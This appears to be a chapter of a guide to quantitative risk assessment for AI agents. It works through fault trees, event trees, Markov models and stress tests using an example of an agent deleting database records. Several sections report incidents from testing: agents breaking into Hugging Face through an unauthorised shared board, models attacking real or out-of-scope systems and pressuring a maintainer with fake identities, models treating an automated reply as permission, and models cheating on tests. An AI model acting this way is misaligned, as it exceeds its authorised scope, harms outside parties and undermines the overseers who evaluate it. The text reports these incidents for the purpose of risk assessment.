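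Halving the delay from 50 minutes to 25 would reduce the wrong deletions from 43 to about 9, and halving the adoption probability instead would reduce them to 10. The company can choose whichever is cheaper, and making agents check with the billing system may well cost less than employing a second engineer for the night shift.

If the engineer halts the agents only after 50 minutes, the 30-minute hold will already have expired for at least six of the 43 deleted records. The database will keep erasing others until she recovers them or stops the process.

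She may also have more to undo than the deletions. Xie and colleagues corrected a planted error at the second, fourth or sixth step of a job. By then, it had contaminated an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work, respectively. These averages show how quickly the repair work can build up, but not that late corrections fail more often, because the count rises with delay almost by definition.

An alarm is of little use if the error keeps spreading while people respond. Xie and colleagues also tested a filter that checks the claims in messages between agents. Depending on its settings, it kept planted errors out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs on average. When the filter could not block messages or send them back, the figure was 3.1%, hardly better than the 2.2% without a filter.

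If the engineer halts only the agent that set off the alarm, the others will keep running, and the agent with the most visible damage may not be the one that started the failure. In an exploratory test, Yu and colleagues disabled one agent and tried to identify it from the changes in all the agents. Their method, which accounts for changes passed on from other agents, found the right one 77% of the time, compared with 43% when they looked only at how much each agent had changed.

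### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger group of agents won such a race in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely source.

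In an independent investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

A diagram of the intended connections between these agents would have had no lines. The spectral radius would have been zero and there would have been no paths to add up, so every calculation in this section would have shown that failures could not spread. An assessor should therefore draw a line wherever agents could exchange information, including through shared folders, logs and websites, and remove it only after testing that the route is closed.

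Using 700 out of 1,200, or 58%, as an adoption probability would be a mistake, because the totals don't show how many agents took up the attack's aim from others. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and agents in the same evaluation could have arrived at that aim separately.

The nine days measure how long OpenAI took to recognise its own agents as the likely source of the attack. They don't measure how long it took anyone to respond, since Hugging Face knew of the attack by 16 July at the latest. An assessment that relied on OpenAI to identify the responsible agents and then halt them would have counted on a protection that arrived a week after the attack had ended. For the database, the engineer needs a control that halts every agent at once, so that she can use it before she knows which one is responsible.

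## Combining the assumptions with fault trees and event trees

The assessor now has an error rate, a response time and an order of failures, and needs to combine them to estimate how often the company will permanently lose a record. Rasmussen's team made similar estimates for reactors using fault trees and event trees. Both methods also work for the database, provided the assessor notices which failures share a cause.

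Two further assumptions keep the example simple. First, the checker uses the same language model as the agent, looks up each customer in the billing system and decides whether to allow the change. Second, every destructive error involves a customer who has logged in during the past month, so the monitor pages the engineer each time.

### Working backwards from the loss

A fault tree has the loss at the top. The assessor writes the events that would bring it about underneath, breaks each of those down in the same way, and stops at failures whose probability somebody can measure or at least estimate. Gates join the levels. Under an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the lower ones do. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. If the lower events are independent, the formulas are:

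AND: p1 × p2 × p3 × …

OR: 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × (1 − p3) × …

For the database, the unrecoverable deletion stands above an AND gate with four events below it:

- The agent makes a destructive error.
- The checker lets it through.
- The engineer doesn't recover the record within 30 minutes.
- The backup doesn't restore it.

Each protection's failure has its own OR gate. The backup fails if the copy is corrupt, if the record is newer than the last copy, or if nobody asks for the record within two weeks. If these probabilities are 1%, 2% and 2%, the probability that the backup fails is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.05.

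The tree also shows which combinations of failures are enough to cause the loss. Each such combination is called a cut set, and it is minimal if leaving out any one of its failures would prevent the loss. Suppose the checker fails if it misjudges a change, or if an outage of the company's login service cuts it off from the billing system and it lets the change through. The engineer fails if she is slow, or if the same outage stops her from logging in. The backup can fail in three ways, so there seem to be 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cut sets, each with the agent's error and one failure of each protection.

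In fact there are only six minimal ones. Three consist of the error, a misjudgement, a slow engineer and one of the backup failures. The other three need only the error, the outage and a backup failure, because the outage disables both the checker and the engineer. (It also prevents staff from restoring a backup, but only until the service returns, so it isn't a reason for the backup to fail.)

The shorter cut sets deserve attention first because fewer things have to go wrong. Suppose the login service is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. At 0.1 errors a day, the agent makes 36.5 destructive errors a year. Outages then lead to about 0.002 losses a year (36.5 × 0.001 × 0.05). An assessor who entered the outage twice, as two independent events, would get a thousandth of that. The company can remove these cut sets by making the checker block every change while it can't reach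 the billing system. The calculations below assume the company has done this.

### Working forwards from the error

An assessor uses a fault tree to find out how a particular loss could happen, and an event tree to find out what could follow from a particular error. The event tree starts with the initiating event and splits at each protection, in the order they act. Here the initiating event is the agent's destructive error, and the first split is whether the checker blocks it. If it doesn't, the next split is whether the engineer recovers the record in time, and if she doesn't, the last is whether the backup restores it. Most analyses need both kinds of tree, with an event tree for each initiating event and fault trees to estimate how often each protection fails.

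The error rates come from the 1,000 clean trials, and the 0.136 comes from the assumed spread of the engineer's response times. The conservative value of 1 means she gets no credit, as under the 30-minute rule. The failure rates for the checker and the backup are invented.

Best estimate: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.136 × 0.05 × 365 ≈ 0.025 losses a year, or one in 40 years

Conservative: 0.6 × 0.28 × 1 × 0.05 × 365 ≈ 3 losses a year

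The event tree shows what happens along the way:

| Per year | Best estimate | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive errors | 36.5 | 219 |
| Errors that get past the checker | 3.65 | 61 |
| Errors that the engineer doesn't reverse in time | 0.5 | 61 |
| Errors that the backup doesn't reverse either | 0.025 | 3 |

These figures count errors, not records. A single bulk change could delete 40,000 records and would still count as one loss.

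Each probability in an event tree depends on what has already happened, which is how the order of failures enters the calculation. The 0.05 assumes that the backup is intact when the agent makes its mistake. If the agent has already damaged the backup, the last branch has only one outcome:

0.6 × 0.28 × 1 × 1 × 365 ≈ 61 losses a year

With best estimates for everything else, the same order gives about 0.5 losses a year, or one every two years instead of one every 40 years.

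### Which assumption matters most

Because the terms are multiplied, the assessor can see the effect of each assumption by changing it alone:

| Assumption | From | To | Effect | Losses a year if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors a day | 0.1 | 0.6 | × 6 | 0.15 |
| Checker misses the error | 0.1 | 0.28 | × 2.8 | 0.07 |
| Engineer is too late | 0.136 | 1 | × 7.4 | 0.18 |
| Backup fails, because the agent damaged it first | 0.05 | 1 | × 20 | 0.5 |

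The first three changes together multiply the result by about 120, and all four by about 2,500. The engineer's response time matters slightly more than the error rate, even though the company may have spent weeks preparing trials to measure the error rate. Whether the agent can reach the backups matters more than either. Removing the agent's access to the backup folder would probably be the cheapest improvement.

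Both estimates also assume a backup failure rate of 0.05, although the company has tried to restore from the backup only once. That attempt succeeded, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at 0.95. Using 0.95 instead of 0.05 raises the conservative result from 3 losses a year to 58, nearly as many as if the agent had damaged the backup. The company would need 59 successful restores with no failures to bring the bound down to 0.05.

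### When protections fail from the same cause

The checker's conservative value of 0.28 allows for a common-cause failure. Staff tested the checker on wrong deletions that they had made up, and it missed 10% of them. But the agent's own errors are the ones that this particular model tends to make, and a checker running on the same model may well make them too. Suppose the two share a blind spot in 20% of the agent's errors, and that the checker misses all of those and 10% of the rest:

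0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

The 20% is an assumption. To measure it, the company would have to run the checker on the agent's real errors, but the agent made none in its 1,000 trials. Staff would first need to collect errors from harder tests.

A shared blind spot limits what the company can gain from more checking of the same kind. If the checker missed only 1% of ordinary errors instead of 10%, its total miss rate would still be 20.8%. Adding a second checker that runs on the same model would do no better. Adding a simple program that blocks the deletion of any customer with a current contract would lower the combined miss rate to 18%, even if the program caught only half of the errors in the blind spot and nothing else.

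Multiplying probabilities as if failures were independent is probably the most common way to understate risk. Protections often depend on the same model, the same login service or the same tired person, so they fail together more often than independent protections would. People usually test protections one at a time, so they know how often each fails but not how often they fail together, and multiplying is the obvious way to estimate that. It makes each new protection seem to divide the risk by ten or twenty.

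Suppose each of three protections fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If a shared cause disables all three one time in 100, they fail together more than ten times as often. Each protection can still fail one time in ten, so testing each one separately would not reveal the difference.

(Under an OR gate, assuming independence overstates the risk if the failures tend to come together. But with three events under the gate, the result can be at most three times too high, whereas under an AND gate it can be hundreds of times too low.)

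The database has a dependence of this kind too, which the assumption about recent logins has kept out of the calculation. Suppose one destructive error in ten concerns a customer who hasn't logged in for over a month, so that the monitor never pages the engineer. These customers are also slow to complain, so suppose that in half of these cases nobody asks for the backup within two weeks. On the best estimates for the agent and the checker, this adds:

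36.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.18 losses a year

The best estimate rises from one loss every 40 years to one every five years, because the engineer and the backup both depend on somebody noticing that the record is missing.

### Where trees fail for agents

A fault tree gives a probability of zero to any path the assessor hasn't thought of. Adding a path later can only raise the total, so the total is more like a lower bound. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about models of AI misuse, which cover only a selection of scenarios. Conservative inputs don't reliably fix this, because a missing path has no input to adjust.

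Event trees also cannot return to an earlier branch. In the database tree, the sequence ends safely once the checker blocks a deletion, but a real agent may reword its reasons and try again. If the checker misses one attempt in ten, independently each time, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The company would have to limit the number of attempts or count a series of them as one event.

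The numbers in a tree also apply to only one version of the agent. A new model can change several of them at once, including the share of its blind spots that the checker also has.

### Bayesian networks and SaferAI's scenario method

A Bayesian network can represent shared causes directly. It is a diagram of events joined by arrows, and each event has a table that lists its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events pointing to it. For the database, "the error falls in a shared blind spot" would have a probability of 20% and an arrow to "the checker misses the error". The table for the second event would list a probability of 100% if the error falls in a blind spot and 10% if it doesn't. The overall probability that the checker misses the error is then 28%, as before.

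The company can also use the network to work backward from a missed error to the probable reason the checker missed it. If staff discover a missed error, the probability that a blind spot was responsible is 0.2 / 0.28, or 71%. The company should therefore look for other customers with the same kind of contract before attributing the miss to chance.

The tables grow quickly, however. An event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, needs 1,024 probabilities. As Jackson and colleagues point out, standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they don't solve the problem of the agent that tries again.

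The research organisation SaferAI uses Bayesian networks with small fault and event trees inside them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method in six steps. They choose scenarios, break each one down into parameters, estimate the risk without AI, choose evidence about what AI systems can do, ask experts how this would change each parameter, and combine the answers. They wrote the method mainly for misuse, where a person uses AI to attack someone, but the basic formula resembles the one for the database:

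yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one model, a criminal group of about ten people with about a million dollars breaks into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in software exposed to the internet, encrypts their data and threatens to publish it. The researchers estimate that, without AI, the group has a 60% chance of getting in. The later steps include running malicious code (50%), gaining wider permissions (70%), moving through the network (65%), carrying out the encryption (80%) and getting the victim to pay (about 30%). Each of these probabilities assumes that the previous step succeeded.

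Their evidence about AI came from two benchmarks, one of hacking puzzles and the other of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and picked five. Nine cybersecurity experts then answered questions such as how likely the group is to get in if a given task is the hardest the AI can solve. For each of ten parameters and five levels of difficulty, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

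To combine the estimates, a computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges and calculated the yearly damage. It repeated this many times. Using one expert's values each time preserves any links between the estimates, since an expert who thinks AI helps a lot with one step may think so about the others.

The experts' answers implied that AI increases the risk considerably, but a minority of very high values pulled the average above the middle half of the results. The researchers also had a language model play five different experts. Its estimates of probabilities were within 15% of the human ones, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human and simulated results for the increase in risk could differ more than tenfold.

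For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers used only simulated experts. In two of these models, the estimated risk fell when attackers had the best AI available at the time. This was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Their assumptions also differ in how cautious they are. The researchers assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. If either assumption is wrong, the estimates are too high. But any route the researchers didn't model is given a probability of zero, and they acknowledge that they probably underestimate rare, extreme losses. The result is therefore neither a best estimate nor a conservative one, and readers can't tell from the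 number alone whether it is likely to be too high or too low.

They measure how much each parameter contributes to an increase by comparing the logarithms of the factors, which turns factors that multiply into shares that add up. For the database, the engineer's response accounts for 41% of the increase from 0.025 to 3 losses a year, the error rate for 37% and the checker for 21%.

### A Markov model of controls

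A Markov model can include time and loops. The system moves between a set of states, and the chance of each move depends only on its current state. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, use states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic. They calculate the probability that an agent reaches the catastrophic state within a chosen time, and measure the value of its controls by a ratio:

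K = probability of catastrophe without the controls / probability of catastrophe with them

Strictly, K compares a baseline policy with one that includes all the controls. For an invented warehouse robot, K was 1.53 over a period of 0.75 seconds, so the controls cut the probability of catastrophe by about a third. For an invented bank agent that processes loan documents, K was 1.34 over the same period, so the controls cut the probability by about a quarter.

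For the database, the best estimates give a ratio K of 10 for the checker, 7.4 for the engineer and 20 for the backup, or about 1,500 for all three. The conservative values give 3.6, 1 and 20, or about 70 for all three. Multiplying the separate ratios is safe only if the protections don't overlap, and Karim and colleagues warn that overlapping controls need a joint model. K also doesn't show how large the risk was to begin with. It is 2 whether a control cuts the risk from 80% to 40% or from two in a million to one in a million.

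They then multiply factors such as the frequency and severity of the threat and divide by K to get a score for the remaining risk. The scores are about 2.6 million for the robot and 970,000 for the bank agent. Karim and colleagues used default parameter values and state that the scores are not calibrated to actual losses, so the scores are suitable only for comparisons, not as sums of money.

A simple Markov model can also get deadlines wrong, because it assumes that the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the system has been there. Suppose the engineer recovers a record after 10 minutes on average, with a constant chance of success each minute. If the database erases the record after exactly 30 minutes, she is too late 5% of the time. If the model instead gives the database a constant chance of erasing it each minute, with an average of 30 minutes, she is too late 25% of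 the time. An assessor who uses such a model for the 30-minute hold needs to add states to represent the deadline.

### Checking whether the answer is right

The usual way to validate a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers can compare a flood model with flood records. According to Jackson and colleagues, this isn't yet possible for catastrophic AI risks, because the catastrophes haven't happened and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for catastrophes would defeat the purpose of the models. The 22 experts at their workshop did not resolve what kind of validation would be good enough in the meantime, or agree on how often to update a model.

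They did suggest two partial checks. An assessor can vary the inputs and see whether the most important ones stay the same. If they do, the conclusion doesn't depend on one doubtful number, though the model can still be wrong. In the database example, the backup and the engineer would probably stay near the top of the list. Researchers can also test one part of a model by experiment, for example by measuring how much AI helps novice hackers with a single step and comparing the result with the experts' estimate.

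Murray and colleagues instead tested a reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who misses more than half of such errors could still catch three out of three by chance.

Workshop participants also favoured building several models with different assumptions, since agreement between them would make the result more credible. Agreement helps only if the models don't rely on the same evidence. Murray and colleagues point out that if testers miss some of what an AI system can do, or the system deliberately does badly in tests, every model that relies on those tests will underestimate the risk. The risk models would then have a common-cause failure, and their agreement would make it harder to notice.

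The company with the database can do better, because the first branches of its event tree come up often. On the best estimates, the agent should make about three destructive errors a month, and three or four a year should get past the checker. If four get past it in the first month, and they didn't all come from one bad session, at least one of the estimates is almost certainly too low. The last branch is much harder to check. The company has a 78% chance of going ten years without a loss if the true rate is one in 40 years, and a 37% chance if it is one in ten years, so a decade without a loss would be weak evidence that the estimate was right.

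## Stress testing the assumptions

The conservative estimate of about three losses a year assumes that the engineer is always too late, that the checker misses 28% of destructive errors and that the backup fails one time in twenty. The company has never timed the engineer and has restored from the backup only once. Unlike more arithmetic, a stress test might show whether the assumed values are right, because it puts the system under severe, specified conditions to see whether it holds.

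It can also reveal failures that the trees leave out. Suppose an event tree ends in a safe outcome once staff restore a deleted record. In a trial, staff restore a record, and an hour later the agent deletes it again because its notes still list the account as closed.

### Four kinds of stress test

A scenario test works through a whole bad situation. For the database, this might be the last working day of December, with 600 changes instead of 200, half the staff on leave and the login service down for an hour. The test shows how problems combine, but if the result is bad, staff may struggle to tell which problem caused it.

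Fault injection avoids that difficulty by breaking one thing on purpose. The company could cut the checker's connection to the billing system and see whether the checker then blocks every change, as assumed in the calculation. Researchers use the same method when they plant an error in a group of agents.

An unannounced drill measures how fast engineers usually respond. Engineers who know a drill is coming keep their laptops open, so an announced drill measures how fast they can respond at best.

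In a reverse stress test, assessors start from a loss and look for conditions that would produce it. Somebody at the company might ask what could destroy all fourteen nightly copies at once, and discover that the storage provider erases an account after an unpaid invoice, a cause of data loss that no one had listed. British banks have had to run reverse stress tests since 2010, starting from the failure of their own business.

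The same idea works with numbers. On the conservative values for everything else:

losses a year ≈ 3.07 × probability that the engineer is too late

If the managers can accept one loss every two years, the risk is acceptable until she is late more than 16% of the time. They can then ask what would make her late that often, and whether it could happen.

### How bank supervisors set the severity

Bank supervisors made the term "stress test" familiar. They write a scenario, usually a deep recession, and estimate how much each bank would lose and how much capital it would have left. In 2009, the US Federal Reserve worked with other regulators to run its first large test, which covered 19 banks.

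Under the Federal Reserve's rule for its harshest scenario, unemployment rises by three to five percentage points, or by more if needed to reach 10%. In the 2025 test it rose by 5.9 points. Because of the 10% floor, the shock is larger when unemployment is low, which is also when lenders are most likely to be careless. The company could adopt a similar rule and test the agent at the volume of the past year's busiest day, or at 600 changes if that day had fewer, so that a quiet year doesn't lead to an easy test.

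Critics have often found the scenarios too mild. The harsher scenario of 2009 assumed average unemployment of 8.9% that year, but it was 9.3%. Unemployment in 2010 stayed below the scenario. In July 2010, European supervisors tested 91 banks and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but in November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The test had counted losses on government bonds only if banks held the bonds for trading, which left out the much larger amounts they planned to keep.

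A scenario can also be severe but test the wrong risk. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and its depositors fled. The bank was not yet subject to the Federal Reserve's stress tests, but it might well have passed them, because the scenarios of the time combined a recession with low interest rates. An assessor could make the same mistake by testing the database only with huge deletions and never with a single deletion that nobody notices.

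People also disagree about how much to reveal before a stress test. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress test models and scenarios for comment before using them. Banks had long complained that they couldn't see how it reached its results. Michael Barr, one of its governors, opposed the plan because he thought it would weaken the tests. The company must also decide how much to tell its engineer. It should probably tell her how it will judge the drills but not when they will happen.

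The Treasury Committee of the UK House of Commons recommended in January 2026 that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run AI-specific stress tests to prepare financial firms for a market shock driven by AI. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had warned in April 2025 that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and make a shock worse. The stress tests would examine the combined effect of many firms' systems on a market, whereas the company needs to know what one agent does to its database, but both have to allow for systems that make the same mistake at once.

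### Running a stress test on an agent

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the assumption. The best candidates in the register have weak evidence and a large effect on the result. In the database example, those are the engineer's response and the backup.
2. Set the severity in writing before the test, so that nobody can soften it afterwards.
3. Isolate the test from real systems.
4. Define the stopping rule: what ends the test early, who ends it, and how many runs there will be.
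5. Run the test and keep a full record.
6. Update the register, whichever way the result points.

The stopping rule should state how many drills to run, because a company that keeps drilling until it gets 20 good results in a row will eventually get them, even with a slow engineer. The early stop needs a separate test. *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian government's November 2026 guidance for hacking tests of AI, advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown and give agents short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. It warns against relying solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards.

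The full record matters because an agent may pass a test in a way that makes the result worthless. If the database agent passes by reading the answer file, for example, the assessor learns nothing about its error rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reads the transcripts of its published capability tests by hand to check that cheating has not inflated the results. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that all five models in one AISI comparison tried to get round the rules of hacking tests, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs.

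### Twenty halt drills

For the halt drill, the company adds invented customers to the live database and gives them recent logins. At a random time, a small program deletes one of them the way the agent would. The clock starts at the deletion, not when the engineer is paged, and stops when she has halted the agent, recovered the record and checked it. She doesn't know in advance that it is a drill.

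Suppose the company runs 20 drills and she finishes all of them within 30 minutes. The reasoning behind the rule of three gives the 95% upper bound on how often she is late. With so few trials, the exact formula is better than the shortcut, which would give 15%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

The assessor can now replace the conservative value of 1 with 0.139:

0.6 × 0.28 × 0.139 × 0.05 × 365 ≈ 0.43 losses a year

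The conservative result falls from about three losses a year to about one every two years and four months, although nothing about the agent has changed. It is also below the managers' limit of one every two years. The table shows how the result depends on the number of drills:

| Drills | Late | Upper bound on lateness | Losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 45% | 1.4 |
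| 10 | 0 | 26% | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% | 0.43 |
| 20 | 1 | 22% | 0.66 |
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 0.15 |

The first few drills make the most difference. The managers' limit requires at least 17 drills with no late response, and one late response in 20 drills is enough to miss it.

The new upper bound is almost the same as the assessor's earlier best estimate of 13.6%. If interventions were late 13.6% of the time, the chance of 20 clean drills in a row would be only about 5%. Either the earlier estimate was too high or the drills were too easy, and the assessor should rule out the second explanation before lowering the estimate.

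Drills can be too easy in several ways. If only five of the 20 took place at night, the upper bound for nights is 45%. If the company postpones a drill because the engineer is on a plane, it leaves out a case it needed to count. Even without postponements, an engineer who is unreachable one time in fifty has a 67% chance of being reachable for all 20 drills. Recovering one record is also simpler than working out which of 40,000 records to recover, so some drills should use bulk deletions.

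However well she performs, she gets no credit for customers who haven't logged in for a month, because the monitor never pages her about them.

### AISI's tests with the safeguards off

The engineer's drills copy real conditions as closely as possible, whereas AISI often removes protections to find out what a model can do without them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of hacking challenges in July 2026, using seven models on two simulated networks. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity.

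In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The overall rate is 8%, but it hides large differences between models. AISI gives the number of runs for the two models involved, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to its own model, Mythos 5:

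| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall rate would probably have been higher if AISI had given Mythos 5 more of the runs. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going out of scope. This mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol, points out that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

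A later test, again with the classifiers off, took place entirely inside a simulation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks. It often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated an automated reply to use its best judgement as approval.

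In OpenAI's own tests, the two newer models ranked in the reverse order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket, a security company, criticises the launch announcement for leaving out less favourable outside findings. Both sets of figures may be accurate, because the tests differed. If so, Astra's rates of 29.2% and 0% depend on the test as well as the model, and an assessor who quotes either has to describe the test.

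The starting point of a test matters just as much. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the July incident from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% is a conditional probability, like those on the later branches of an event tree. It applies only to runs that reach that point, which most runs do not.

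None of these figures is an error rate for ordinary work. If an assessor applied the 29.2% rate to an agent that corrects addresses and does ten tasks a day, they would predict about three attacks a day. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The assessor also cannot simply scale the figure down, because nobody has measured how much of it depends on the missing classifiers, the hacking task or the signs that the environment was simulated.

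The results should also count as evidence when the agent may have recognised a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This supports the earlier worst-case assumption that the agent may do anything its login permits in the database.

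The most recently published of these tests also left out human intervention. AISI announced in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had automated protection but no security staff or incident responders. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which might give a real security team plenty of time if it noticed the attack early. A conservative estimate of the time available should start from the fastest run instead of the median.

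Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a misconfiguration also made that test more severe than AISI had planned, by giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than intended. AISI plans to run separate tests that start outside and inside the network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautions that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

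### When the test itself does harm

A misconfigured test can harm outside systems as well as give a misleading result. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The tests used another company's environment, which a misconfiguration had left connected to the open internet. In one case, a model published a malicious package to a public software registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of the affected organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

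Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 runs, so about one run in 47,000 reached a real system. At that rate, the 300,000 trials needed to support an error rate of one in 100,000 would cause about six such incidents. Trials of address corrections are much less dangerous than hacking tests, but the company still has to count the risk of the test as part of the risk of the agent.

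An agent that has been told it is isolated may still have access to real systems. SC Media describes a test that the company Irregular ran for OpenAI, in which the model was told it had no internet access when it did. A fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise.

AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection, and its agents did not break out of their sandbox, the environment that separates them from its other systems. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but general security monitoring, which was not designed to watch the test, did not raise the alarm until 28 July. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. An assessor who measured only the time from alarm to shutdown would leave out about three days of detection time.

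AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most of its testing only after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

The company can apply that principle before its first test. A copy of the database may still contain working passwords for the email service and the real backup folder, so an agent that deletes backups during a test could delete the real ones. Staff should remove those passwords, block outgoing connections and then try to reach the real systems from inside the copy. The halt drills have to use the live alarm and database, so the program that deletes records should have permission to delete only those of the invented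 customers. If staff can't confirm that a test is isolated, they should postpone it and keep the worst-case value in the register.

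## Deciding how pessimistic to be

Each worst-case value that stays in the register raises the estimated losses. A single one may do little harm. The main objection to conservative assumptions is that they compound, so when an assessor multiplies several cautious values, the result can be far more cautious than any of them.

### How caution compounds

Suppose a risk is the product of three independent factors, each with a lognormal distribution of the same spread. The assessor takes the 95th percentile of each, a value with a one-in-twenty chance of being too low, and multiplies the three. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of three bell curves, each with standard deviation σ:

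sum of the three 95th percentiles = 3 × 1.645σ ≈ 4.93σ above the median

standard deviation of the sum = √3 × σ ≈ 1.73σ

4.93 / 1.73 ≈ 2.85 standard deviations, or about the 99.8th percentile

The cautious values add up faster than the spread because a very high value of one factor usually coincides with ordinary values of the others. The same calculation works for other numbers of factors:

| Factors set at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Chance that the true value is higher |
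|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 |

*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) gives the general result and notes that the effect is also called "creeping safety". *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) also expresses the effect as a ratio, the cautious result divided by the true percentile the assessor was aiming for. If each of three factors has a 95th percentile ten times its median, the cautious result is 1,000 times the median of the product, while the true 95th percentile is only 54 times the median. The ratio is about 18. Cullen found the effect dramatic in some risk assessments and much smaller in others. It is small, for example, when one factor is far more uncertain than the rest.

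For the database, the conservative result of three losses a year is about 120 times the best estimate. If the conservative values for the error rate, the checker and the engineer were each a 95th percentile, and the best estimates were medians, the true 95th percentile would be about 0.44 losses a year. The managers can accept 0.5. Compounding alone could therefore decide whether they let the agent run. (This is only a rough check, since the engineer's conservative value is the highest possible one, not a 95th percentile.)

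The Safety Case Forum recommends using conservative values for about two factors and means for the rest, since only the overall result has to be conservative. With the three factors above, this puts the overall result at about its 99th percentile, while using only one conservative value puts it at about the 96th. Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, proposes using the mean for uncertain values, because the mean of a skewed distribution rises as the uncertainty grows. If a factor's 95th percentile is ten times its median, its mean is 2.7 times the median, and if the 95th percentile is a hundred times the median, the mean is 50 times the median.

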